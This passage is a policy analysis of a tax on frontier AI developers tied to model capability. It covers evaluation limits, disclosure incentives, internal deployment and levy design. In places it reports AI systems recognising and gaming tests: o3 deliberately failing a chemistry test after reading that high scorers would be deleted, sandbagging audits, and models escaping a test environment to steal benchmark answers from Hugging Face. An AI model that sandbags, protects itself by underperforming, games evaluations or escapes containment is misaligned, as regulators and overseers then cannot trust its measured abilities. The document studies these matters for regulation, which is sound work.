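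Measurements of evaluation awareness also depend on the set-up. Questions that brought out awareness in one model could work little better than chance on another, and the scores varied with which company's model had produced the records of real use. Li and colleagues corrected for both problems, but a tax office adjusting for evaluation awareness would have to measure one uncertain quantity to correct another.

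A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. Researchers can sometimes see this awareness in the model's written reasoning, but they miss it when the model doesn't mention it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AISI in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It mentioned this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who relied on what the model wrote would have concluded that awareness was falling.

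Later figures are hard to combine into a trend. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness in about 9% of transcripts, but in a different evaluation from AISI's. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* notes that Anthropic found more voiced awareness in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 or Mythos, though another of Anthropic's measures suggested the opposite.

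A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its score. During a BrowseComp run, Opus 4.6 guessed which test it was taking and used the guess to get around the task. *The Evaluation Differential* observes that it did so with the same reasoning ability the test was supposed to measure. A regulator therefore can't assume that an aware model's true capability is higher than its score.

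### Deliberate underperformance

O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test. The material included a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to protect itself. The experiment shows that a model can sandbag without its developer's help, but the situation was artificial, and the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary tests.

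A levy would also give developers a motive to arrange sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on how well testers would detect it. In this experiment by AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed in certain tests, and a second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify those two. The second team found only one of them and wrongly flagged the three others, so it classified one model in five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly, which is fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

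False accusations would be a serious problem for a tax office. Suppose 5 of 50 models are sandbagging, and a detection method catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the honest ones. It flags 4 sandbaggers and 9 honest models, so more than two-thirds of its accusations are wrong. (Taylor and colleagues tested too few models to estimate real rates, so these percentages are invented.)

More encouragingly, further training brought out full performance in every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so the improvement didn't reliably show which models were. A regulator may not need to know that to set a levy, however. If the levy is based on what a model can do after thorough elicitation, an accurate score matters more than identifying which models were sandbagging.

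The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that training a model on perfect answers to reveal hidden capabilities may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where such answers are hard to provide. The method also requires permission to train the model, which outside testers often don't have. The institute tried ten detection methods and found none reliable, and the promising ones needed more access than testers usually get.

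Researchers had trained the models in the experiment to underperform. Taylor and colleagues count this as a limitation, since a model that reasons about whether to sandbag might give itself away, or might find cleverer ways to resist testing. But they also say their set-up represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, which is the case that matters most for a levy.

According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading. Both kinds of evidence depend on the developer's cooperation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve its published report, terms a tax inspector could hardly work under. METR says it changed no conclusions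 as a result, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Training compute as a substitute

Training compute avoids most of these difficulties. It doesn't depend on a harness or on how well the model performs. An auditor can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. For example, if 30,000 chips each do 400 trillion useful operations a second for 100 days, the total is about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above New York's threshold.

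Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, though it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding. If so, a levy on training compute would have cost OpenAI less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

A model first learns from a huge collection of text, in a stage called pre-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that new methods for teaching models to reason in the next stage, post-training, allowed a developer to cut pre-training by a factor of ten without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million and $2 million. A 10% levy on these costs would fall from $20.2 million to $2.2 million, with no change in capability.

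A developer can also use more compute and get a disappointing model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued in January 2025, before either GPT model was released, that almost all the major AI rules assumed larger pre-training runs were the main source of progress, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. The compute for that reasoning is used after training, so a training threshold doesn't count it. Astra's results also show the limits of such a threshold, since its score on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% while its training compute stayed the same.

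Epoch AI expected the gap between compute and capability to be partly temporary. Developers could increase post-training quickly only while it was a small part of total compute, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. If so, compute will again rise with capability from one generation to the next, but it will still be unreliable for comparing models of the same generation from developers with different methods.

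Even a count of training compute needs a definition. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which a count of the final training run leaves out. A regulator must also decide how to count distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Suppose the large model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the small one 5 × 10²⁵. The small model is below New York's threshold if the regulator counts only its own training, but well above it if the regulator adds the large model's. If the large model helps to train ten small ones, a regulator that adds its compute each time will count the same compute ten times.

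### Indices, revenue and expert judgement

A benchmark index combines many tests, so a single faulty or saturated test distorts it less, but any weakness the tests share still affects the index. An average can also hide a large gain in the ability a regulator cares about most. If an index gives equal weight to ten skills, a model that goes from 20% to 90% on cyberattacks and stays the same on the other nine gains only 7 points.

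Revenue is only loosely linked to capability, but companies already report it and accountants already check it.

Evaluators fall back on expert judgement when their measurements fail. METR used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Developers judge their own models too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol at the company's "High" level for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but below it for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 judges the model to be no more capable overall than the company's Claude Fable 5.

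Judgements like these can take account of cheating, saturation and odd results, which no formula can. They are also hard to appeal against, because a panel that rates a model "High" may not be able to say exactly where the line was, even to a company that owes $50 million as a result.

The comparison below is a rough assessment, and the costs in particular would depend on how thorough the regulator wanted to be.

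| Measure | Accuracy | Cost | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | Good for one skill in one set-up, until models reach the top score | Fairly low; each of ARC Prize's Astra runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000 | High, because effort, harness and sandbagging all affect the score |
| Benchmark index | Better for general ability, but can hide one dangerous skill | Moderate, because old tests need replacing | Moderate, because a developer has to affect many tests |
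| Training compute | Rough, and worse when methods change | Low | Moderate, through distillation and work outside the final run |
| Revenue | Poor | Low, because companies already report it | Moderate, by moving sales between products or affiliates |
| Expert judgement | Potentially the best for a specific danger, but experts may disagree | High, since it takes skilled people and deep access | Low if experts have full access, high if the developer controls what they see |

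The measures that are easy to collect and hard to dispute are the poorest indicators of capability. Regulators can still use compute and revenue to decide which companies to look at, as New York and California do. Charging a different amount for each step in capability requires a much more accurate measure, and none of these is accurate enough to support a high marginal rate.

### Models that never leave the company

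All of these measures depend on the regulator knowing which models exist. Developers also use models internally, sometimes long before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) focuses on internal models that do privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data or evaluating other models.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, say that models a company uses internally may carry more risk than the ones it sells, because the company may run them with fewer safeguards and let them write code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Internal models also influence the development of later models. The paper quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

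A levy on revenue or tokens sold collects nothing from a model that its developer uses only internally, and neither does a levy on test scores if it covers only released models. Suppose a developer builds a model with *k* = 14, keeps it for its own research and sells a version with *k* = 8. Under the kinked levy, which charges 20 for each unit above 8, the developer owes nothing for the version it sells. It would owe 120 if the levy also covered the internal model.

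Kwon and Casper compared the American and European rules as they stood in January 2026. California and New York explicitly covered internal use, but left important terms such as "extensively" undefined. Both states required summaries of the risks from internal use rather than the underlying test data, and neither had an independent way to check the summaries. New York's register lists developers but not the systems they run internally. The EU requires developers to provide a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a company's code and model weights, but the officials would first have to know which company to investigate.

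Outsiders learn about a released model from customers, researchers, journalists and competitors. They don't have these sources for a model used only inside the company, so the regulator depends on what the company tells it. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable model internally. The developer would still decide whether a model was substantially more capable.

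Compute works better than the other measures for unreleased models, because a large training run needs chips and electricity whether or not the company sells the result. It is less useful for tracking changes after training. A company can keep adjusting an internal model and connecting it to other systems without ever releasing it, so a score from January may be wrong by March. When one model can call on several others, rewrite their code and start new training runs, it is also unclear what the regulator should test. Separate scores for each model could miss what the models can do together.

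## Will developers test and disclose if the results cost them money?

A regulator that can't see inside an AI company depends on what the company chooses to find out and to report. Economists have studied both choices since the 1980s, but mainly for firms that sell to consumers, so their results apply to a levy only by analogy. AI companies' conduct provides some direct evidence, though none of them owed a levy because of a test result.

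### Why silence can be expensive

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods at no cost will do so even if no law requires it. The seller with the best goods discloses first, to avoid being taken for average. That lowers the average quality among the sellers who haven't disclosed, so the next best discloses too, and so on down to the seller with the worst goods, who gains nothing by disclosing. Buyers then assume that any seller who stays silent has the worst goods. Economists call this process unravelling.

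Under a levy, developers want to look weak, so the unravelling starts with the weakest. Suppose four developers at *k* = 9, 10, 11 and 12 face the kinked levy of 20 for each unit of *k* above 8. Each can prove its capability for free, and the regulator charges silent developers for the average capability of the silent group. If all four stay silent, each pays 50. The developers at 9 and 10 would owe only 20 and 40 if they revealed their results, so they do. The average of the other two is 11.5, so each would pay 70 by staying silent. The developer at 11 therefore reveals its result and pays 60, which leaves the developer at 12 to pay the full 80.

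A legislature could skip these steps by passing a law that charges the top rate to developers that don't report test results. The EU's presumption about models above its compute threshold already puts a similar burden on developers.

In many markets, sellers stay silent anyway. Restaurants, for example, usually didn't display their hygiene reports until a law made them. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the conditions that unravelling needs, including free disclosure, sellers who know their own quality, and buyers who draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the last condition in laboratory experiments. Participants with private information revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. This matters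 less for a levy, because a tax office can apply a set rule to silence instead of relying on suspicion.

Two other explanations in Dranove and Jin's survey fit AI better. Cigarette makers have avoided discussing long-term harm even when their own brand was less harmful, because the subject puts people off all cigarettes. An AI developer might likewise prefer not to publish proof that its model is less dangerous than a rival's. A firm with a good result today may also keep quiet because people will expect another next year, when its result may be worse.

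### Weakness is hard to prove

A developer that wants a lower levy has to show what its model can't do. This is harder than showing what it can do, because a low test score is weak evidence of inability. The developer at *k* = 9 and a developer at *k* = 12 that hardly tried could submit the same low score.

If the regulator accepts low scores, the developer at 12 will submit one. If it rejects them all, every developer pays the top rate of 80, including the one that should owe 20, and the levy becomes a flat fee. The regulator therefore has to decide how much testing a developer must do to prove it is weak. A stricter standard catches more strong developers but costs honest weak ones more.

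A small developer can use records of its chips and electricity to prove that it never had enough computing power for a very large training run, even though it can't prove what its model is unable to do. These records are easier to check than a model's capabilities, which is one practical advantage of using training compute to decide which developers are exempt from a levy.

### When a developer may not know

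Unravelling can also fail because some firms have nothing to reveal. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. He argued that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

Suppose capabilities of 9, 10, 11 and 12 are equally common among developers. Half of the developers have tested their models and know their capability, the other half don't know, and the regulator can't tell who has tested. The regulator charges every developer that discloses nothing for the expected capability of all such developers.

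| Developer | Owes on true capability | What it does | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, *k* = 9 | 20 | Reveals | 20 |
| Tested, *k* = 10 | 40 | Reveals | 40 |
| Tested, *k* = 11 | 60 | Stays silent | 56.7 |
| Tested, *k* = 12 | 80 | Stays silent | 56.7 |
| Untested | 50 on average | Has nothing to reveal | 56.7 |

The unravelling stops halfway. The developer at 12 saves about 23 by passing as one that doesn't know what its model can do, and developers that haven't tested their models pay on average nearly 7 more than they should. AI developers can believably claim ignorance because they often learn what a model can do only after months of use.

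### Choosing not to find out

Developers decide whether to test, which the example has so far left out, and disclosure rules affect that decision. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. In their model, a firm has more to gain from testing if it may withhold bad results. Customers also distrust a firm that discloses nothing, so it loses sales if it doesn't test. Firms learn less about their products' risks when the law requires them to disclose everything they find.

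The same thing happens under the levy in the table. When disclosure is voluntary, a developer that tests pays 43.3 on average, because it reveals a 9 or a 10 and hides an 11 or a 12. One that doesn't test pays 56.7. A test is therefore worth 13.3 to the developer. (This fits the assumption that half of them have tested if half can do so for less than 13.3.)

Now suppose developers must report every result, and the regulator charges those that don't test as if their capability were the average, 10.5. A developer that doesn't test pays 50, and one that does also pays 50 on average, since its result may be 9 or 12. Testing doesn't change the expected levy, so a developer with no other reason to test would skip it and save the cost.

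Polinsky and Shavell prove that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of what firms already know, while voluntary disclosure leads them to learn more, especially good news that they are happy to share. The advantage of voluntary disclosure is smaller for dangerous AI, because the public most needs the bad news, which developers could then hide. If a model can break into hospital computers, hospitals need to know so that they can fix the weaknesses before an attack.

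In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that sellers who are allowed to stay silent have too much incentive to investigate. Some of what they learn only helps them get a better price, and compulsory disclosure removes the reward for learning it. Similarly, a developer that spends 13 on a test just to reduce its tax bill wastes that money unless the result also helps someone make the model safer, so less testing isn't always a loss.

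However, Shavell's result depends on how much the seller knows beforehand. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* reports that when owners know more than buyers even before investigating, compulsory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure can sometimes do better. The paper concerns asset sales, but AI developers are in a similar position because they watch a model improve during training and can often guess a result before paying for the test. A developer that expects a 12 would rather not confirm it, but a regulator could draw its own conclusion from the missing test, as consumers do in a variation that Polinsky and Shavell describe.

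There is little evidence that disclosure duties make companies test less. Dranove and Jin give the hypothetical example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the findings. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some AI developers from rigorous testing. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and two co-authors worked there, so the warning comes partly from inside the industry. But the paper doesn't cite a developer that cancelled a test for this reason.

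### What a duty to test can repair

Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it could make them disclose everything without losing any information. But a duty to test covers only what the regulator thinks to specify. US bicycle makers have to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers have to test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic.

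A rule that requires AI developers to test whether their models can help with cyberattacks has the same gaps. It also has to specify how thoroughly developers must try to elicit the skill, because otherwise a short, half-hearted test could satisfy it. If a rule requires 100 hours of attempts to elicit a dangerous skill that usually appears after 300, the developer can stop at 100, truthfully report that it found nothing, and pay the lower rate.

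Charging untested developers the top rate gives them a stronger reason to test. In the example, an untested developer would pay 80 instead of 50, so a test that it must report would be worth 30. But the developer would still want the lowest score it could get, so the top rate can't make it try hard on the test.

The problem is smaller if the charge depends on actual harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary and compulsory disclosure then have the same effect, because customers expect full compensation and so don't care about the test results. The firm still wants to know how dangerous the product is, since it will pay for the damage. An AI developer would have the same reason to test if it expected to pay for the harm its model caused, though a disaster could cost more than the developer owns.

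### Reasons to look capable

Customers, investors and prospective employees all reward a developer for having a capable model. In the running example, customers pay 100 for each unit of *k*. If a developer at *k* = 10 convinced everyone that its model was at 8, it would save 40 in levy and lose 200 in revenue. Hiding capability from everyone would be profitable only if the levy were more than 100 per unit.

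The developer would do better still by telling customers 10 and the regulator 8. Doing this in public is risky because the regulator can read the advertisements. It's easier in private sales or investor talks, or if customers and the regulator use different tests and the developer can choose which results to publish.

Customers also care about only some capabilities. A company will pay more for a model that writes better software, but few customers want one that is better at making a pathogen. Developers therefore have a much stronger commercial reason to avoid low scores when a levy is based on coding tests than when it is based on tests of help with biological weapons. A low score on the weapons tests pleases both the regulator and customers.

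Cybersecurity falls in between, because the same skill helps both attackers and defenders find weaknesses. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers who wanted to use its models for cyber defence. The rating was a warning, but security teams could also read it as evidence that the model would be useful to them.

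### How OpenAI has rated its own models

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing dangerous capabilities, has two main risk levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs extra safeguards. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified safeguards strong enough for that level. OpenAI rates its own models, so its choices show what a developer does when a higher rating brings costs.

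OpenAI has made several choices that went against its immediate interest. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical risk, although it lacked definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later that year, it rated the model below High for cybersecurity but expected later models to reach that level soon.

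GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model passed the company's thresholds for solving security puzzles, attacking real web applications, and attacking a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It gave the rating because it couldn't rule out that the model had the ability.

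GPT-5.3-Codex scored close to its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on two of the tests. It scored 90% on the web applications, compared with 87% for the older model, and the two matched on the puzzles. A developer facing a $50 million charge for a High rating could easily have used the system card's list of each test's limits to argue that the evidence fell short.

OpenAI was also cautious in how it treated refusals. A model sometimes declines to answer a question about biology, which lowers its score without showing that it doesn't know the answer. On one test, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately safe answer 30% of the time. OpenAI counts both refusals and safe answers as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a model answered 50 of 100 questions correctly and refused 30, OpenAI would treat its score as 80%. Under a levy of $1 million per percentage point,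 counting the refusals as successes would cost the developer an extra $30 million.

Because of the High rating, some customers don't get the model they chose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how monitoring software sends high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber skills. But OpenAI expected this to affect only a very small portion of traffic.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is the clearest case of a developer giving its own product the worst available rating. However, outside experts had been arguing for weeks that OpenAI's models might already have reached that level.

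### Disputes over ratings and missing reports

Those experts were responding to a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a stronger, unreleased system. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer specific questions about whether the models met the Critical standard. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete.

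The definition was open to interpretation. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and the founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough. He still thought that the models met the definition on a plain reading. OpenAI had reason to wait for its review before deciding, but Critical was also the rating with the most expensive consequence. Under a levy, the interpretation of vague phrases like this one would affect how much a developer owes.

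The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The group claimed that a High cybersecurity rating should have triggered safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

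OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it needed those safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the allegation remained unproven.

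OpenAI had rated the model High without being sure, then argued that the rating required less than critics thought. A developer can therefore choose a cautious rating and still limit the requirements that come with it. Under a levy, the same argument could arise over which discounts apply, or whether the developer of a High model that lacks autonomy should pay the full rate.

Some safety reports have arrived late or not at all. TechCrunch reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its first safety report on the model weeks later, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card because it didn't consider the model a frontier one. These cases show that companies will delay or skip voluntary reports when they are in a hurry or decide that a model isn't a frontier model, though neither case shows that a company was hiding a dangerous result.

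OpenAI's cautious ratings are good evidence that a developer will sometimes report a high capability when it doesn't have to, but weak evidence of what it would do under a levy. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, can rewrite them, and decides what each rating requires. A cautious rating also protects its reputation if something goes wrong, whereas under a levy the same rating would cost it money. Outsiders see only the ratings a developer publishes and can't tell which tests it decided not to run.

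### Cars that recognised the test

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows how far a company may go to pass a test that decides whether it can sell its product. US regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, so the company could sell cars that passed without the cost and inconvenience of meeting the standard in everyday use.

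Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by putting portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In their 2014 results, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, made by BMW, generally stayed within the limit. Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems before admitting the truth in September 2015, after regulators made clear they wouldn't approve the following year's models without an explanation. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

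This was deliberate fraud against a pass-or-fail standard. Carbon dioxide ratings in Europe are a closer parallel to a levy, because many countries base car taxes on them. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had also commissioned the road tests, estimated that new cars' real emissions were about 9% above their official ratings in 2001 and 42% above them in 2015. Much of the gap came from legal or tolerated ways of preparing cars for laboratory tests. With the 2015 gap, a car rated at 100 grams per kilometre would emit about 142 on the road, so a tax of €1 per gram would raise €100 instead of €142.

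Like carmakers, AI developers may be tempted to prepare specially for a fixed, familiar test, and some models can already recognise tests without any help from their developers. But the researchers caught Volkswagen because anyone could rent a car and drive it. Outsiders can similarly check an AI model by using it as customers do, but only if the company has released it rather than kept it internal.

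### Telling the regulator and telling rivals

Public test results help outsiders catch cheating, but they also let developers see how close their competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, suggests that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In its model, developers can cut safety to get ahead, and the winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, is the chance of avoiding a disaster. Bova and colleagues later added a windfall clause to this model.

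Suppose two developers each have a capability drawn at random from a known range, and each considers a safe win by its rival half as bad as a disaster. The model's formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What developers know | Capability from 0 to 2 | Capability from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 19% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% |

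A developer that doesn't know who is ahead gains little by cutting safety, because a small cut probably won't decide the race. If both developers know that the leader is ahead by only 0.02, a small cut is decisive, and the leader's safety falls to 0.04. A leader that knows it is ahead by 0.5 or more can keep full safety and still win. Publishing results therefore makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer.

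Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger, and in this example both kinds of knowledge are worse than ignorance. But developers can't remain ignorant of their own models, especially if the law makes them test, so the choice is between the last two rows. When capabilities vary widely, publication raises the danger from 19% to 23%. When they vary less, it lowers the danger from 56% to 42%, because a developer that knows it is weak, but not how strong its rival is, cuts safety even if the rival is far behind. These results support caution about publishing, but not a general rule of secrecy. The paper's model leaves out the main benefit of testing, which is that a developer may find a danger and fix it.

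If developers reported to the regulator in confidence, each would know only its own results. But the levy could reveal those results to others. If a company's accounts show that it paid 40 under the kinked levy, a rival can work out that the company's model is at *k* = 10. Once a company releases a model, competitors can test it themselves, so confidentiality matters most for models still in development.

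Kolt and colleagues would have developers report details of training methods and upcoming training runs only to government. Safety test results and evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports. They suggest removing the company's name where a report could damage its reputation, but accept that readers may guess it from the tests. Guessing would often be easy, because there are only a handful of leading developers. Sharing evidence of dangerous capabilities helps rivals prepare for the same danger, but they may also learn from it how far ahead the leader is.

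Fewer people can also check confidential reports. The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's published framework and its public account of the release. If OpenAI had sent those documents only to a regulator, the regulator's staff would have had to notice the gap between them.

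## Which designs weaken the incentive to hold back or hide?

A developer can reduce a capability-linked levy by building less, testing less or showing less. Most designs discourage only one or two of these responses, and the few that discourage all three have other weaknesses, such as the risk that developers collude. Most designs come from economic theory or from the regulation of utilities and hospitals. Two papers propose designs for AI, but test them only on simulated companies and small models, not on developers that owe a levy.

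### Fixing the terms in advance

In the two-year example, the able developer gained 20 by stopping at *k* = 6 in year one, because the regulator used that year's result to set the next year's fee. If a law fixes the fee for both years at the start, stopping early costs the developer 80 and saves it nothing.

But when a schedule ends, the regulator will want to use what it has learned to set the next one. Suppose it sets the fee for five years at a time, based on the model it sees in the last year of the old schedule. Stopping at 6 in that year costs the able developer 80 and saves it 100 in each of the next five years. A longer schedule therefore means the developer holds back in fewer years, but has a much stronger reason to do so in the last year of each schedule.

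A regulator can weaken the incentive to hold back by basing the new fee on the average of all five years of the old schedule. One weak year then lowers the fee by only 20 a year. At 10% interest, five years of that saving are worth about 76, less than the 80 it costs to hold back.

Governments rarely promise fixed terms for long. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* observes that regulatory contracts in Britain are unusually long but typically last no more than five to seven years. It also seems hard to ban renegotiation that would benefit both sides, so a company can't be sure that the terms of even a signed contract will stay the same.

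A fixed schedule also becomes outdated as technology improves. Suppose the government sets a threshold at *k* = 8 so that the levy applies to the able developer, which builds to 10, but not to the weaker one, which builds to 6. If the cost of building any given model halves over five years, they would build to 20 and 12 without a levy, and the threshold would no longer separate them. A law that raised the threshold by 15% a year would have reached about 16 by then, which would still separate them. But legislators would have had to guess the speed of progress, and a model at 12 may be dangerous even if it is no longer among the best.

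A government could fix the levy schedule for five years and keep a separate power over dangerous models, such as the two-stage release policy of Guerreiro and colleagues. The developer would still have some reason to make its models look weak, since safety duties also cost money. It would also still have a reason to reduce this year's bill. If the levy is 20 per unit of measured capability, a developer saves 20 for each unit it doesn't build or doesn't show.

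### Smooth rates

Under a notch, a small difference in capability can change the fee by a large amount. With the earlier fee of 100 at *k* = 9, a developer whose model is at 9.1 saves 100 by making it look like an 8.9. If the fee were instead 20 for each unit above 9, the developer would save only 2 by doing so.

The rate has to change smoothly all the way up. Suppose the government replaces the notch with a charge of 25 per unit between 9 and 13, so the bill reaches 100 at 13 and stays there. Developers that would otherwise build models between 9 and 11.5 now stop at 9. Nobody builds a model between about 11.8 and 14.3, because a developer that gets that far does better by going past 13, where the bill stops rising. This gap is 2.5 units wide, compared with about 4.5 under the notch.

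A levy of 5(*k* − 9)² above 9 would leave no cluster and no gap, because its marginal rate starts at zero and rises steadily. A developer that would otherwise build to 10 would stop at 9.5, and one that would otherwise build to 13 would stop at 11. But this rate matches the harm only if each further unit of capability does more damage than the last.

Smooth rates also require more accurate measurements. With a notch at 9, the regulator only needs to know which side of 9 a model is on, while a smooth levy requires an accurate score for every model above the starting point. METR's 95% interval for one OpenAI model runs from 5 to 40 hours. With that much uncertainty, much of a smooth levy would depend on chance.

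### Comparing developers with each other

Basing revisions on the whole industry's average reduces the ratchet effect, as in the earlier five-developer example. Calculating a developer's charge without its own result removes the effect entirely. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed this for regulated monopolies. Each firm's price depends on the costs of identical firms elsewhere. The firm can't change that price, so it keeps whatever it saves, and in equilibrium every firm cuts its costs by the socially efficient amount.

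Shleifer compares the scheme to the way Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays hospitals a set amount for each type of diagnosis. A hospital that treats a patient for less than that amount keeps the difference.

Suppose three able developers each face a year-two fee equal to half the average profit that the regulator infers for the *other two*. If all three build to 10 in year one, each pays 250. If one stops at 6, it gives up 80 and still pays 250, so it gains nothing by holding back alone. Its own fee also gives it no reason to skimp on tests or hide its results.

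However, all three could agree to stop at 6. Each would then lose 80 in year one and save 100 in year two, the same gain of 20 as under the ratchet. A one-time deal is fragile, because a developer that secretly builds to 10 ends up with 850 instead of 770. But companies that face the same charge every year can punish a cheat later, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers. They may also want a deal to avoid racing each other, since both developers in the earlier race would have made more by stopping at 10 than by competing up to 14. Competition law usually forbids such agreements, but enforcers would have to distinguish an agreement from a year of slow progress.

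Yardsticks are also unfair if developers differ in ways the regulator can't see. If one of the three developers is weaker, it owes half of its rivals' average profit of 500 and keeps only 50 of its own 300. The two stronger developers pay 200 each. Shleifer's scheme can adjust for observable differences, such as the number of chips a developer owns, but not for a better training method that a developer keeps secret.

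Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Benchmarking or Yardstick Regulation* recommends general measures, such as an electricity company's cost per kilowatt-hour, over narrow ones, such as its line maintenance cost per kilowatt-hour. A general measure lets the company choose the cheapest way to improve. For AI, a narrow measure such as one coding test would also be easier for a few companies to manipulate together.

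### Letting developers choose their terms

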